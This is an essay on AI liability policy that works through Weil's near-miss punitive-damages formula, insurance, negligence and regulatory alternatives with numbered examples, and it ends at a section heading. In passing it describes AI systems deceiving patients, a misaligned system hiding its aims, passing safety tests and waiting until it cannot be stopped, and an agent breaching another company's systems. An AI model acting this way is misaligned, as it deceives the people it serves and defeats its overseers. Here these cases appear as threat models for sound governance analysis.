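Polinsky and Shavell take a harm that has occurred and divide it by the chance of being held liable for it. Here a court divides the expected harm from a catastrophe by *q*, the chance of being held liable for a near miss. If *q* is 10 percent in the clinical trial, the total should be $2 billion divided by 0.1, or $20 billion. Out of ten similar deployments, about one will lead to a near miss and a lawsuit. Each of the ten exposed other people to $2 billion of expected harm, so the award in that one lawsuit has to cover all ten.

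Yet the $20 million per patient in Weil's example adds up to only $2 billion. That is the right total if the near miss was certain to happen, and he gives no reason to think it was.

The discrepancy comes from *CT*. In the post, Weil defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm. A few paragraphs later, he writes that estimating it is just a matter of finding out how much harm the system "has actually done", because the developer will presumably have taken it off the market. These can be very different amounts. If a near miss has a 10 percent chance of happening and would do $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million, but the harm done once it happens is $10 million.

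If *CT* is the expected harm, each patient's $100,000 is a tenth of it, so each patient receives a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million. The hundred patients together receive $20 billion, which is *N*/*q*. Their shares add up to ten instead of one, which is how the formula divides by *q*. If *CT* is the harm done, each patient receives a hundredth of $2 billion, and the total is only *N*. A developer that pays $2 billion with probability 10 percent expects to pay $200 million, or *qN*, which is a tenth of the risk it created.

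This also changes which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose the developer can halve either the likelihood of the catastrophe or the frequency of near misses, without changing the other.

| Precaution | Reduction in expected catastrophic harm | Saving in punitive damages if *CT* is expected harm | Saving in punitive damages if *CT* is harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of catastrophe | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
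| Halves the chance of a near miss | $0 | $0 | $100 million |

When *CT* is the harm done, the developer gains as much from avoiding lawsuits as from making the system safer, so it will do whichever is cheaper. It would also turn down a $150 million precaution that prevents $1 billion of expected harm. When *CT* is the expected harm, suppressing incidents saves the developer only the compensation for them, which is $500,000 here.

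Expected harm is the definition of *CT* that fits Weil's aims. He writes that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and that reducing *CT* without reducing *N* should not lower their expected punitive damages unless they eliminate compensable harm altogether. If *CT* is instead the harm done, the second claim holds for precautions that make near misses less severe, but not for those that make them rarer. The harm done is easier to measure, but it leaves out deployments that were just as dangerous and happened not to injure anyone.

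Even with the right definition, courts have to keep *q* up to date. If the developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 5 percent and courts don't adjust, they award $20 billion in half as many cases, and the expected payment falls to $1 billion. The correct award is now $40 billion. This is Craswell's problem with uniform multipliers on a much larger scale, and a jury may not like doubling the award against a company that has fewer accidents.

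The same thing happens if victims can't always trace their injuries to the system. Suppose 10 percent of deployments lead to a near miss but only half of those lead to liability. *CT* should then be the $500,000 of compensation the developer expects to pay, not the $1 million of harm it expects to cause. Using $1 million would again leave half of the catastrophic risk uncharged.

As *q* gets smaller, the award grows without limit. If *q* were one in a thousand, the award for the same clinical trial would be $2 trillion. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the scheme doesn't work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce near misses first.

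Deterrence depends on what the developer pays, so the patients don't need to keep the money. Letting them keep $200 million each could attract many doubtful plaintiffs. Weil's draft discusses legislation to divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

Developers might also learn little from such awards. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a paper that favors having the government insure these risks, describes the awards as a very oblique and noisy signal, unlikely to lead to much more care. A company can't learn what to change from a $20 billion judgment over a drug trial. Weil sees this as a strength, since developers know more than courts or regulators about how their systems might fail, and he wants developers to have to work out what to change. He also thinks random errors by juries matter little as long as the awards are right on average. That may hold for a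 company that can pay a $20 billion judgment, but a company that would go bankrupt at $10 billion doesn't lose twice as much when the jury doubles the award.

### Judging the risk as of deployment

By the time of a trial, everyone knows more about the system than its developer did when releasing it. Weil points out that this knowledge can both raise and lower estimates of the risk. A system that has deceived patients is more likely to have been misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer didn't intend. But the developer will probably withdraw or retrain it, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe, perhaps to almost zero by the time the jury meets.

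Weil therefore fixes *N* at the time of training or deployment. The jury asks what a reasonable person would have estimated then, given what the developer knew or should have known. Without "should have known," a developer could lower its damages by not running safety tests. Weil doesn't think there is always one correct figure, and he would let the jury choose within the range of reasonable estimates. If those estimates put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe anywhere from 0.02 to 2 percent, *N* could be anything from $200 million to $20 billion.

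It's less clear how much the accident itself should count. In the post, Weil writes that experts may use it to decide which routes to catastrophe to study, but should not change their probabilities because it happened. Elsewhere, he says one advantage of liability over regulation is that the way a system fails gives the jury new information about the risk. He came closest to reconciling these positions on AXRP, where he said that a failure can reveal what the developer knew or should have known, but that jurors shouldn't update too much. For example, if the system had told similar lies in testing, its lies to patients would help show that the developer had been warned.

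An example shows why too much hindsight would be a mistake. Suppose 4 percent of systems like this one are misaligned and the rest are harmless. A misaligned system has a 5 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. Otherwise, it causes a near miss that reveals the misalignment, and the developer is held liable. At deployment, the risk of catastrophe is 4 percent of 5 percent, or 0.2 percent, so *N* is $2 billion. The probability of a near miss that leads to liability is 4 percent of 95 percent, or 3.8 percent. The right award is therefore $2 billion divided by 3.8 percent, or about $53 billion.

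A court using hindsight would reason that because the system turned out to be misaligned, it had posed a 5 percent risk all along, so *N* was $50 billion. That is almost the right award without dividing by *q*. If the court then divided by *q*, it would award $1.3 trillion. This would charge the developer far too much, because raising *N* after the accident and dividing by *q* both correct for the fact that only some deployments end up in court. A court that made neither correction would award $2 billion, which is too little.

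Hindsight can be much less accurate than this. If only half of the misaligned systems that avoid catastrophe reveal their misalignment, the right award doubles to about $105 billion, but a court using hindsight still awards $50 billion. Estimating *N* as of deployment and then dividing by *q* gives the right answer in both cases.

### How much harm counts as too much to pay for

Harm belongs in *N* only if nobody could pay for it, so the scheme needs a limit above which harm counts as non-compensable. Weil's draft set that limit at $1 trillion, while he thinks the largest current liability policies cover $10 billion. On AXRP, he suggested starting with a low limit and letting the developer prove that it could cover more. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, *N* would exclude smaller harms because ordinary compensation would cover them.

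Nobody knows how large a risk insurers could cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, uses about $20 billion as an amount for which insurers could feasibly cover all or most of the loss. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues expect the size of the largest insurable risk to become a central question for insurers and policymakers.

The choice of limit matters most for mid-sized disasters. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $500 million, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion. If the limit is $1 trillion, the disaster counts as compensable and is excluded from *N*. The developer then expects to pay only 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million.

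With the limit at $10 billion, the full $500 million goes into *N*. The developer pays that amount through near misses and still expects to pay $100 million for the disaster itself, so it pays $100 million too much in all. Counting only the $40 billion that it couldn't pay would correct this exactly. In this example, though, a limit that is too low does less damage than one that is too high, which supports Weil's suggestion to start low. For human extinction, all of the harm belongs in *N* because the developer pays nothing afterwards.

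The developer also has to be able to pay the award for the near miss. If it can raise at most $20 billion, the $20 billion clinical trial award would use all of it, even before the developer paid compensation. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.4 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would be $40 billion and half would go unpaid. The developer would have no financial reason to reduce the risk from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, because it would lose $20 billion either way.

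In the extinction version of the example, *N* alone is $80 billion, and with *q* at 10 percent the award is $800 billion. A developer is more likely to be able to pay for the risk of a catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself, so Weil's scheme reduces the judgment-proof problem, but it doesn't remove it. He concedes that a system with a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe would produce an award too large to pay. The insurance requirement is meant to stop developers from deploying systems whose risks they can't cover.

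### Why Weil wants strict liability

The calculations so far assume that the developer has to pay for a near miss. Under negligence, the patients would first have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented their injuries. If they can't, they receive neither compensation nor punitive damages. A developer that took reasonable care therefore has a *q* of zero and is never charged for *N*.

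Weil expects this to happen often, because nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable AI system that is reliably safe. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he said courts would probably look for an off-the-shelf technique that a reasonable developer would have used. He doesn't expect them to ask whether the company should have waited six months for better ways of inspecting the model, or built a narrower system for scientific work instead of a large language model.

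If Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can cover the decision to release a system at all, negligence would also cover some of the decisions that most worry Weil.

Weil thinks products liability wouldn't help much, although lawyers usually describe it as strict. It applies to commercial sellers of products, so it would miss a system that a company built for its own use, and it might not cover software at all. Where it does apply, a company is strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as one car in a million leaving the factory with faulty brakes. The AI equivalent would be shipping a copy of the model with the wrong weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), which isn't the failure people fear. For a defective design, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so the court is back to asking what a careful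 developer could have done.

Strict liability would also reward precautions that nobody has invented yet. A negligence rule gives developers a reason to adopt established safety practices but little reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability with an award of *N*/*q*, a developer that found a way to cut *N* from $2 billion to $1 billion would save $1 billion, even if no court had heard of the method. This is probably Weil's best argument, since AI's safety problems are unsolved.

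Weil's claim that strict liability is easier to apply is weaker here than usual. Courts would no longer have to judge the developer's care, but they would have to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil agrees that this is harder, but replies that regulators face the same problem whenever they decide how strict a rule should be, and have to solve it earlier, with less information.

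When the right precaution is already known, negligence can work with a much smaller award than strict liability. The $150 million precaution in the earlier example halves the chance of catastrophe. If courts award only $2 billion after a near miss and *q* is 10 percent, the precaution saves the developer $100 million under strict liability, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that skips it expects to pay $200 million and one that takes it owes nothing, so the developer will spend the $150 million. Negligence keeps Shavell's poorer injurers careful for the same reason. The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on how many important precautions are still unknown and how many dangerous systems a careful company would not build.

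Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that liability should discourage a project only when the project's risks exceed its expected benefits, and that if AI companies create benefits they can't charge for, governments should subsidize those benefits directly instead of excusing the companies from paying for risks. This is sound economics if juries estimate *N* about right. But a developer that expects juries to put *N* at $20 billion will drop a system that would bring in $5 billion, even if the true *N* is $2 billion and the system should go ahead.

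### Getting to strict liability

Courts could treat AI development like blasting, as an "abnormally dangerous activity" subject to strict liability, only if it were uncommon and created a foreseeable and highly significant risk of harm even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be over whether it is dangerous enough. He thinks courts could decide that it is without a radical change in the law, but judges would find it strange to treat any software development like blasting, and he doesn't expect them to do it unprompted.

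The idea has gained support since he wrote the draft. Porcaro (2026) took it up in July, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had taken nearly a week to notice that it was responsible. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no one can fully remove. By October, Kahn reported in Fortune that strict liability had gained a lot of support, though he warned that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

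Weil has also helped to write bills in Rhode Island and New York that are narrower than the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, a developer would be strictly liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company between the user and the developer intended the result or could reasonably have anticipated it. The clinical trial seems to fit, because a human recruiter who tricked patients into a harmful trial would be committing a tort, and the people running the trial didn't want that. The rule would not cover a terrorist attack planned with an AI system, because the user intended the harm.

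*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, by Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, also recommends strict liability for only some AI harms. It suggests that the law might become more lenient toward technologies that prove safer than what they replace, as self-driving cars may.

One company may train a model, another adapt it to a particular task and a third sell it. Weil would apply strict liability to each company whose step was abnormally dangerous, and negligence to the others. In many states the plaintiff could then collect the whole judgment from any liable company, which could ask the rest to contribute. This is useful for an award of *N*/*q* because the plaintiff can pursue the liable company with the most money.

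Weil prefers legislation to waiting for judges. Companies respond to the damages they expect, so a scheme that worked perfectly might never produce an award. But courts can't set a rule until a suitable case reaches them, and if AI advances quickly, developers may make the most dangerous decisions before the first such case has gone to trial. A statute could establish beforehand what developers would have to pay for a near miss. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, from October 2026, Weil (2026) was still calling for changes to the law that would make AI companies answer for catastrophic risks.

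## The case for other instruments

Most of Weil's critics agree with him that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe, but they would rather change the liability rule, make developers pay in advance, hold AI companies responsible for one another, or regulate them. Weil would accept some of these as additions to his scheme. Some critics doubt that juries could quantify catastrophic risk. Weil replies that any program for reducing the risk rests on an estimate of its size, whether or not anyone writes it down. That is largely true, but the alternatives differ in who makes the estimate, when they make it, and how exact it has to be.

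### Negligence when the firm may go bankrupt

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a firm better incentives than strict liability when an accident could bankrupt it. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm unless it adopts one of three safety regimes. He doesn't do the calculation for strict liability, but it is simple if the cost of precautions doesn't come out of the $5 billion.

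| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Expected harm to others | Firm's expected loss | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

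The comprehensive regime is best for society, but it is the worst for the firm, which will choose the basic regime. Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one would cost the firm $40 million more and save it only $25 million, even though the move would reduce expected harm by $1 billion.

If courts apply negligence and treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, a firm that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing if disaster strikes, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic regime. The advanced regime is cheaper for the firm as long as the chance that a court would find it careful is above 60 percent.

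Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the firm a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, depending on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. With these numbers the incentive would be too small, because the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, while a firm with the basic regime expects to pay $60 million in all, even if every court would find it negligent. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the firm would stay with the basic one, like the poorest injurers in Shavell's model. To get the most safety from this firm, courts would have to set a standard below the comprehensive regime.

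Negligence keeps its advantage over some range of wealth. The firm would adopt the advanced regime once its assets passed $4 billion under negligence, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. For the comprehensive regime, the thresholds are $30 billion and $37.5 billion. These amounts are small for a company like Google, but multiplying every dollar figure in the example by a hundred would not change the firm's choices.

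Ramakrishnan also considers how the liability rule affects who wins arguments inside the company. Under negligence, the company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices partly protects the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't say that, and the decision may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about risk.

Weil's main objection to negligence still applies, because this example assumes that all three regimes have already been invented. Combining strict liability with negligence wouldn't give the advantages of both. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that makes developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable and leaves existing negligence claims in place. Under such a law, a careful firm would still owe damages, so it would lose the reward that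 makes negligence work near bankruptcy. Neither rule would matter if the catastrophe closed the courts.

### The same ceiling on awards after a near miss

Weil's answer to bankruptcy is to collect the money before the catastrophe. Under the basic regime, *N* for Ramakrishnan's developer is 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, which the firm can pay. But it pays only after a near miss for which courts hold it liable, so the award has to be *N*/*q*, where *q* is the probability of that happening. If *q* is 10 percent, the award is $20 billion, four times the firm's $5 billion in assets. The firm could pay only the $5 billion, so its expected payment would be $500 million, a quarter of the expected harm it created.

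The next table adds near-miss awards to strict liability, with *q* at 10 percent under every regime. It leaves out compensation for the near miss itself.

| Safety regime | *N* | Correct award | Firm can pay | Expected near-miss payment | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion | $500 million | $600 million |
| Basic | $2 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $500 million | $560 million |
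| Advanced | $1 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $500 million | $575 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $2 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $405 million |

The firm still has no reason to move from basic to advanced, because a near miss would ruin it either way. But it now has a good reason to adopt the comprehensive regime, where the award drops below the value of the firm's assets. So the awards can improve the firm's choice even when most of them are too large to collect.

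This result depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the remaining risk. If the jury put it at 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, it would award $4 billion. The comprehensive regime would then cost the firm $605 million in all, and the firm would return to the basic regime. The ceiling also gives the firm a reason to prevent near misses without making the system any safer. Normally courts would raise the award as near misses became rarer, but they can't take more than the firm has. At the basic regime, halving *q* would save the firm $250 million without changing the catastrophic risk.

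Near-miss awards would do more good here under negligence. If courts required the comprehensive regime, a firm that complied would spend $200 million and one that stayed with the basic regime would expect to pay $560 million. The firm would comply even if juries' estimates of *N* were far off. Weil thinks state courts have the power to award such damages in ordinary negligence cases.

An award too large to pay can also make a firm more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a company waiting for a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose the developer has its $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion. If it does nothing, its owners lose everything. Rushing out a new model with a 10 percent chance of earning $30 billion would leave them with $15 billion if the model succeeds and no worse off if it fails. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI company in this position would race even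 faster toward superhuman AI. He is writing about firms that have caused enormous harm, but Weil's scheme could put a firm in the same position after a fairly small accident.

### What compulsory insurance adds

People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against the part they can't pay, so economists have studied requiring them to. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of coverage, a fair premium is $5,000, so he has more reason to consider whether the activity is worth it. If the insurer can observe how careful he is and sets the premium accordingly, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 instead of $100.

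If the insurer can't see how careful an insured person is, insurance usually makes him less careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident and the premium leaves him with less to lose. Shavell finds that requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets may then work better than requiring insurance. Either requirement can also shut out people who ought to take part in the activity. With full coverage, the fair premium in the example is $10,000. Someone who would gain more than that from the activity should go ahead, but can't if he doesn't have $10,000 yet. An AI start-up whose profits are years away could have the same problem.

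If Ramakrishnan's developer had to insure for the full $200 billion, and the insurer could see which safety regime it used, fair premiums would be $2 billion for the basic regime, $1 billion for the advanced one and $200 million for the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, but no insurer sells such a policy. Weil thinks the largest policy available is about $10 billion. With that much coverage, the developer would choose the advanced regime. It would choose the comprehensive one only if it had to buy at least about $32.5 billion of coverage.

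Insurance could also pay the near-miss awards. The fair premium for a 10 percent chance of owing $20 billion is $2 billion, which equals *N*. The developer could afford this premium and would pay it whether or not a near miss happened. Insurance therefore removes the ceiling, as long as insurers can cover $20 billion, the law lets them cover punitive damages, and they can predict what juries will award. This makes the insurance requirement much more important to Weil's scheme than it may look.

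Weil's other reason for requiring insurance is that some developers don't believe in the danger. On AXRP he gave the example of Meta, where the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed existential risk. Liability won't worry a company that thinks the chance of a catastrophe is zero, but an insurer whose business is to avoid underpricing risks may still refuse to cover it. Weil suggests that a regulator set the required coverage for a system by estimating the worst harm it could do, and that the developer be allowed to deploy the system if it can find an insurer and afford the policy. The insurer would then have to estimate the probability of that harm.

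Cristian Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate the risks most, while insurers tend to charge extra for uncertainty. He proposes copying much of the American system for nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

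Trout thinks nuclear insurance shows that insurers can act almost like regulators. The insurers pool their money and send engineers to inspect the plants. One group of insured utilities must also join the industry's own safety body. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's top two executives lost their jobs. Van der Merwe and colleagues had also suggested the nuclear system as a model. Weil rejects the comparison because, he says, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to do that for highly capable AI. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the extreme risks that a liability cap would pass to the public.

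Insurance doesn't always make clients safer. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) collects cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic AI risks, with one specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. A developer could not use its own insurance company to meet the requirement. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

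Others doubt that insurance and strict liability would help without further conditions. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing after an accident has nothing to insure. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off even if it makes AI safer, because the cost of insuring them against injury may rise by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is serious for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes, where the main purpose of liability is to prevent the harm.

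### When there is no more money to take

Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, found that a government using both fines and prison should raise the fine as far as it can before adding any prison time. A fine transfers money, while prison costs the public money and takes years from the prisoner. By this reasoning, courts should take a developer's assets first and threaten its executives with prison only if that isn't enough.

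Ramakrishnan suggests an intermediate step, in which a legislature makes directors and officers pay personally if their company causes a catastrophe and had not hired independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. Their savings would hardly help the victims of a $200 billion disaster, but the prospect of losing those savings might change how they act. However, he doubts that any such change to liability would be enough. Personal penalties also have a limit, since nobody can serve more than a lifetime in prison, and imposing them requires a working court. The remaining options are to control what the company does before a catastrophe or to charge it in advance for the expected harm.

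### Paying the government in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure what private insurers can't. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. For Ramakrishnan's developer, a fee equal to *N* would be $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the firm would choose the comprehensive regime. Nobody has to divide by *q*, because the developer always pays. If the developer can't afford the fee, the training run doesn't happen, whereas a damages award it can't afford comes only after the accident.

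The fee requires a risk estimate for every large training run before it starts. A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks people for their own answer and a prediction of others' answers, then rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. If respondents expect 20 percent of the group to put a risk above 1 percent, and 30 percent do, those 30 percent earn a reward. People tend to think their own opinion is more widely shared than others think it is, so an honest answer usually offers the best chance of a reward as long as most other people are honest.

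Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, and would fine anyone who colluded. Even so, the method only rewards honest answers, and the fee will be wrong if the experts all make the same mistake.

Trout criticizes the nuclear program for charging plants according to their power output, which gave operators no reason to take any other precaution. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on computing power, and his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers who used the same amount would get the same risk estimate, even if one was much more careful. The survey would have to ask about each developer's safety measures for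 the fee to reward them.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they thought useful, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. Under the usual quadratic funding formula, a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million, while one that gets $4 million from a single developer receives nothing extra.

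Trout has four objections to Weil's scheme. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate due process. Accidents that reveal catastrophic risk might be hard to find. Courts' estimates would be improvised and erratic, and would leave out much of what experts know. Finally, the awards would send developers such an unclear signal that they might spend on lawyers instead of safety.

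Weil replies to the first objection that legislatures could authorize the awards. He grants the second if near misses are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. He relies on expert witnesses to answer the third, as in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, and considers the fourth a strength. These replies don't remove the main advantage of Trout's fee, which is that every developer pays *N*, whereas under Weil's approach one developer in ten has to pay ten times as much.

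### A tax on risk

Trout says his fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people. Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax and likes such taxes in general, but on AXRP he explained why he thinks AI is different. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and is easy to measure, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, victims can often tell which system hurt them, but two systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Weil wants to tax misalignment, and a tax on size would also fall on developers that had solved alignment.

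If the government charged the developer in Ramakrishnan's example $1 billion regardless of its safety measures, the developer might drop the project, but if it went ahead, it would still choose the basic regime. A tax improves safety measures only if it varies with the actual risk, and Weil doubts that anyone can assess a system's risk before its release. If regulators could, he says, they might as well decide directly whether to allow the system.

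Weil thinks a jury would be better informed, because it has seen how the system failed. But that knowledge is of limited help when the jury must judge the risk as of deployment. The jury's main advantage is that it has fewer systems to assess. A tax requires an estimate of *N* for every system, while Weil's scheme requires one only for systems that cause a near miss. However, his scheme also requires an estimate of *q*, which a tax doesn't.

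The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a compromise in which courts still impose punitive damages after an accident, but by a fixed formula. The award would grow with the number of items the accident matched on a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks this is arbitrary because the items all count equally and many of them, such as whether a system was improving itself, don't have a yes-or-no answer. He would be happy for a legislature to adopt a formula that followed the risk more closely, if somebody could find one.

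### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI company causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other leading AI companies pay the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

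Suppose there are five companies like Ramakrishnan's, each with $5 billion. The one choosing a safety regime can't lose more than its own $5 billion, so on its own it would still choose the basic one. Moving to the advanced regime would reduce its four rivals' expected losses by $25 million each, or $100 million in total, and leave the company itself only $15 million worse off in expectation. The rivals could pay it the difference, refuse to work with it, or agree on common safety standards. The five companies still wouldn't gain enough to justify the comprehensive regime, which would cost another $150 million and reduce their combined expected losses by only $100 million.

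Friedman hopes and expects that companies will monitor one another and share safety tools, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. He recognizes that a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay for them. His simplest remedy is to charge the rivals only after the company responsible has lost everything. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, so he also considers lower thresholds, with the company repaying its rivals over time. He measures riskiness mostly by size, so a company that spent more on safety wouldn't necessarily owe a smaller share.

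Weil's point about estimates applies least to this proposal. A court would only have to measure harm that had already happened, and the companies would estimate the probabilities when deciding how hard to press each other. But the proposal depends on courts finding the first company liable, as Friedman says, and it fails when the harm exceeds what the whole industry owns. Five companies with $5 billion each could cover a $20 billion disaster but not a $200 billion one. It also fails if the disaster leaves no courts to make them pay, which is the kind of disaster that led Weil to seek payment beforehand.

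### Rules before release

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't be the main way of governing the most advanced AI. In a 2024 newspaper article he had argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are emerging while understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

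A rule that applies before release binds a developer regardless of how much money it has. If the government can refuse permission to release a model, a company with $5 billion is in the same position as one with $5 trillion.

Weil objects that regulators would need to know more than juries. On AXRP he argued that regulators must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it, while liability leaves the second question to developers. If a regulator required the comprehensive regime and it didn't work, every company would have wasted $200 million on it. A developer that expected to pay for the risk would have a reason to notice the failure and try something else. Weil admits that perfect rules might be better than liability, but he doesn't expect Congress or an agency to write them.

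Weil is right that rules require knowledge of particular precautions, but they can work with a much rougher estimate of the risk. In the example, moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and reduces expected harm by $800 million. A regulator who had overestimated that benefit fivefold would still be right to require the move. Under his near-miss awards, doubling the estimate of the remaining risk was enough to make the developer return to the basic regime. Requirements to test systems and disclose the results need even less precision. A regulator only has to think the danger worth investigating, and the tests would improve everyone's later estimates.

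Weil accepts some regulation. He wants any new law to explicitly preserve tort claims, so that developers who follow the rules can still be sued. He also thinks direct rules may be needed for open-source models and for protection against hacking by foreign governments. He adds that liability has little influence on government agencies that use AI and may be hard to enforce against foreign developers, though most national regulation is also hard to enforce against companies that can move abroad.

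Weil doesn't think any policy short of banning such systems can stop a developer from releasing one that everybody had good reason to believe was safe and that then kills everyone. But a developer can also miss a danger that an outside expert would have seen. An independent tester might catch that mistake before release, while courts can't award the punitive damages Weil proposes until a smaller accident has happened and someone has sued.

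## Whether smaller incidents would come first, and how companies would respond

Weil's scheme can work even if near misses are rare, as long as developers think a dangerous system could well cause one. If each developer had a 10 percent chance of owing $20 billion, about nine in ten would never owe it, but all of them would have that risk to consider when deciding how carefully to train and test a system.

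The amount a developer expects to pay depends on its own estimate of the near-miss liability probability, *q*. If a court sets the award at $20 billion because it puts *q* at 10 percent, a developer that puts it at 1 percent expects to pay only $200 million. A developer that thinks its system will either work or fail all at once, with no smaller accident first, expects to pay nothing, even if it agrees with the court about how dangerous the system is.

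### Failures that come without warning

Punitive damages are hardest to apply to a system that can conceal its aims until it can achieve them. The system in Weil's clinical trial example lied to patients, and they found out. A more capable system with larger goals would have reason to run the trial honestly, pass its safety tests and wait until nobody could stop it. Nobody would be hurt in the meantime, so there would be no plaintiff to seek damages.

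Weil concedes that developers would have "inadequate incentives" to reduce risks of this kind.

But a route to catastrophe doesn't always need near misses of its own. If a system that might be biding its time also makes cruder mistakes that injure people, the jury in one of those cases can count the hidden danger in the expected catastrophic harm, *N*, and the developer saves money by reducing it. The trouble is that more capable systems may make fewer crude mistakes just as the hidden danger grows. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion and releases three systems, each more capable than the last:

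| System | *N* | *q* | Correct award | Developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | $1 billion | 20% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Middle | $2 billion | 5% | $40 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Latest | $4 billion | 1% | $400 billion | $20 billion | $200 million |

The latest system is four times as dangerous as the earliest, yet the developer expects to pay a fifth as much for it. Once the correct award exceeds what the developer can pay, its expected payment depends only on *q*, so it falls as near misses become rarer. Insurance could raise the amount the developer can pay, though probably not to $400 billion.

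Some dangers produce no lawsuits even though nobody is hiding anything. A terrorist who gets useful advice from a chatbot but then fails in his laboratory injures no one. Weil adds harms too diffuse or indirect for a tort suit, such as AI-driven election interference. He also describes a developer that publishes details of its model and so helps slower rivals catch up. The leading companies may then hurry and take less care, but nobody could sue the developer that published the details for that.

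### The breach of Hugging Face

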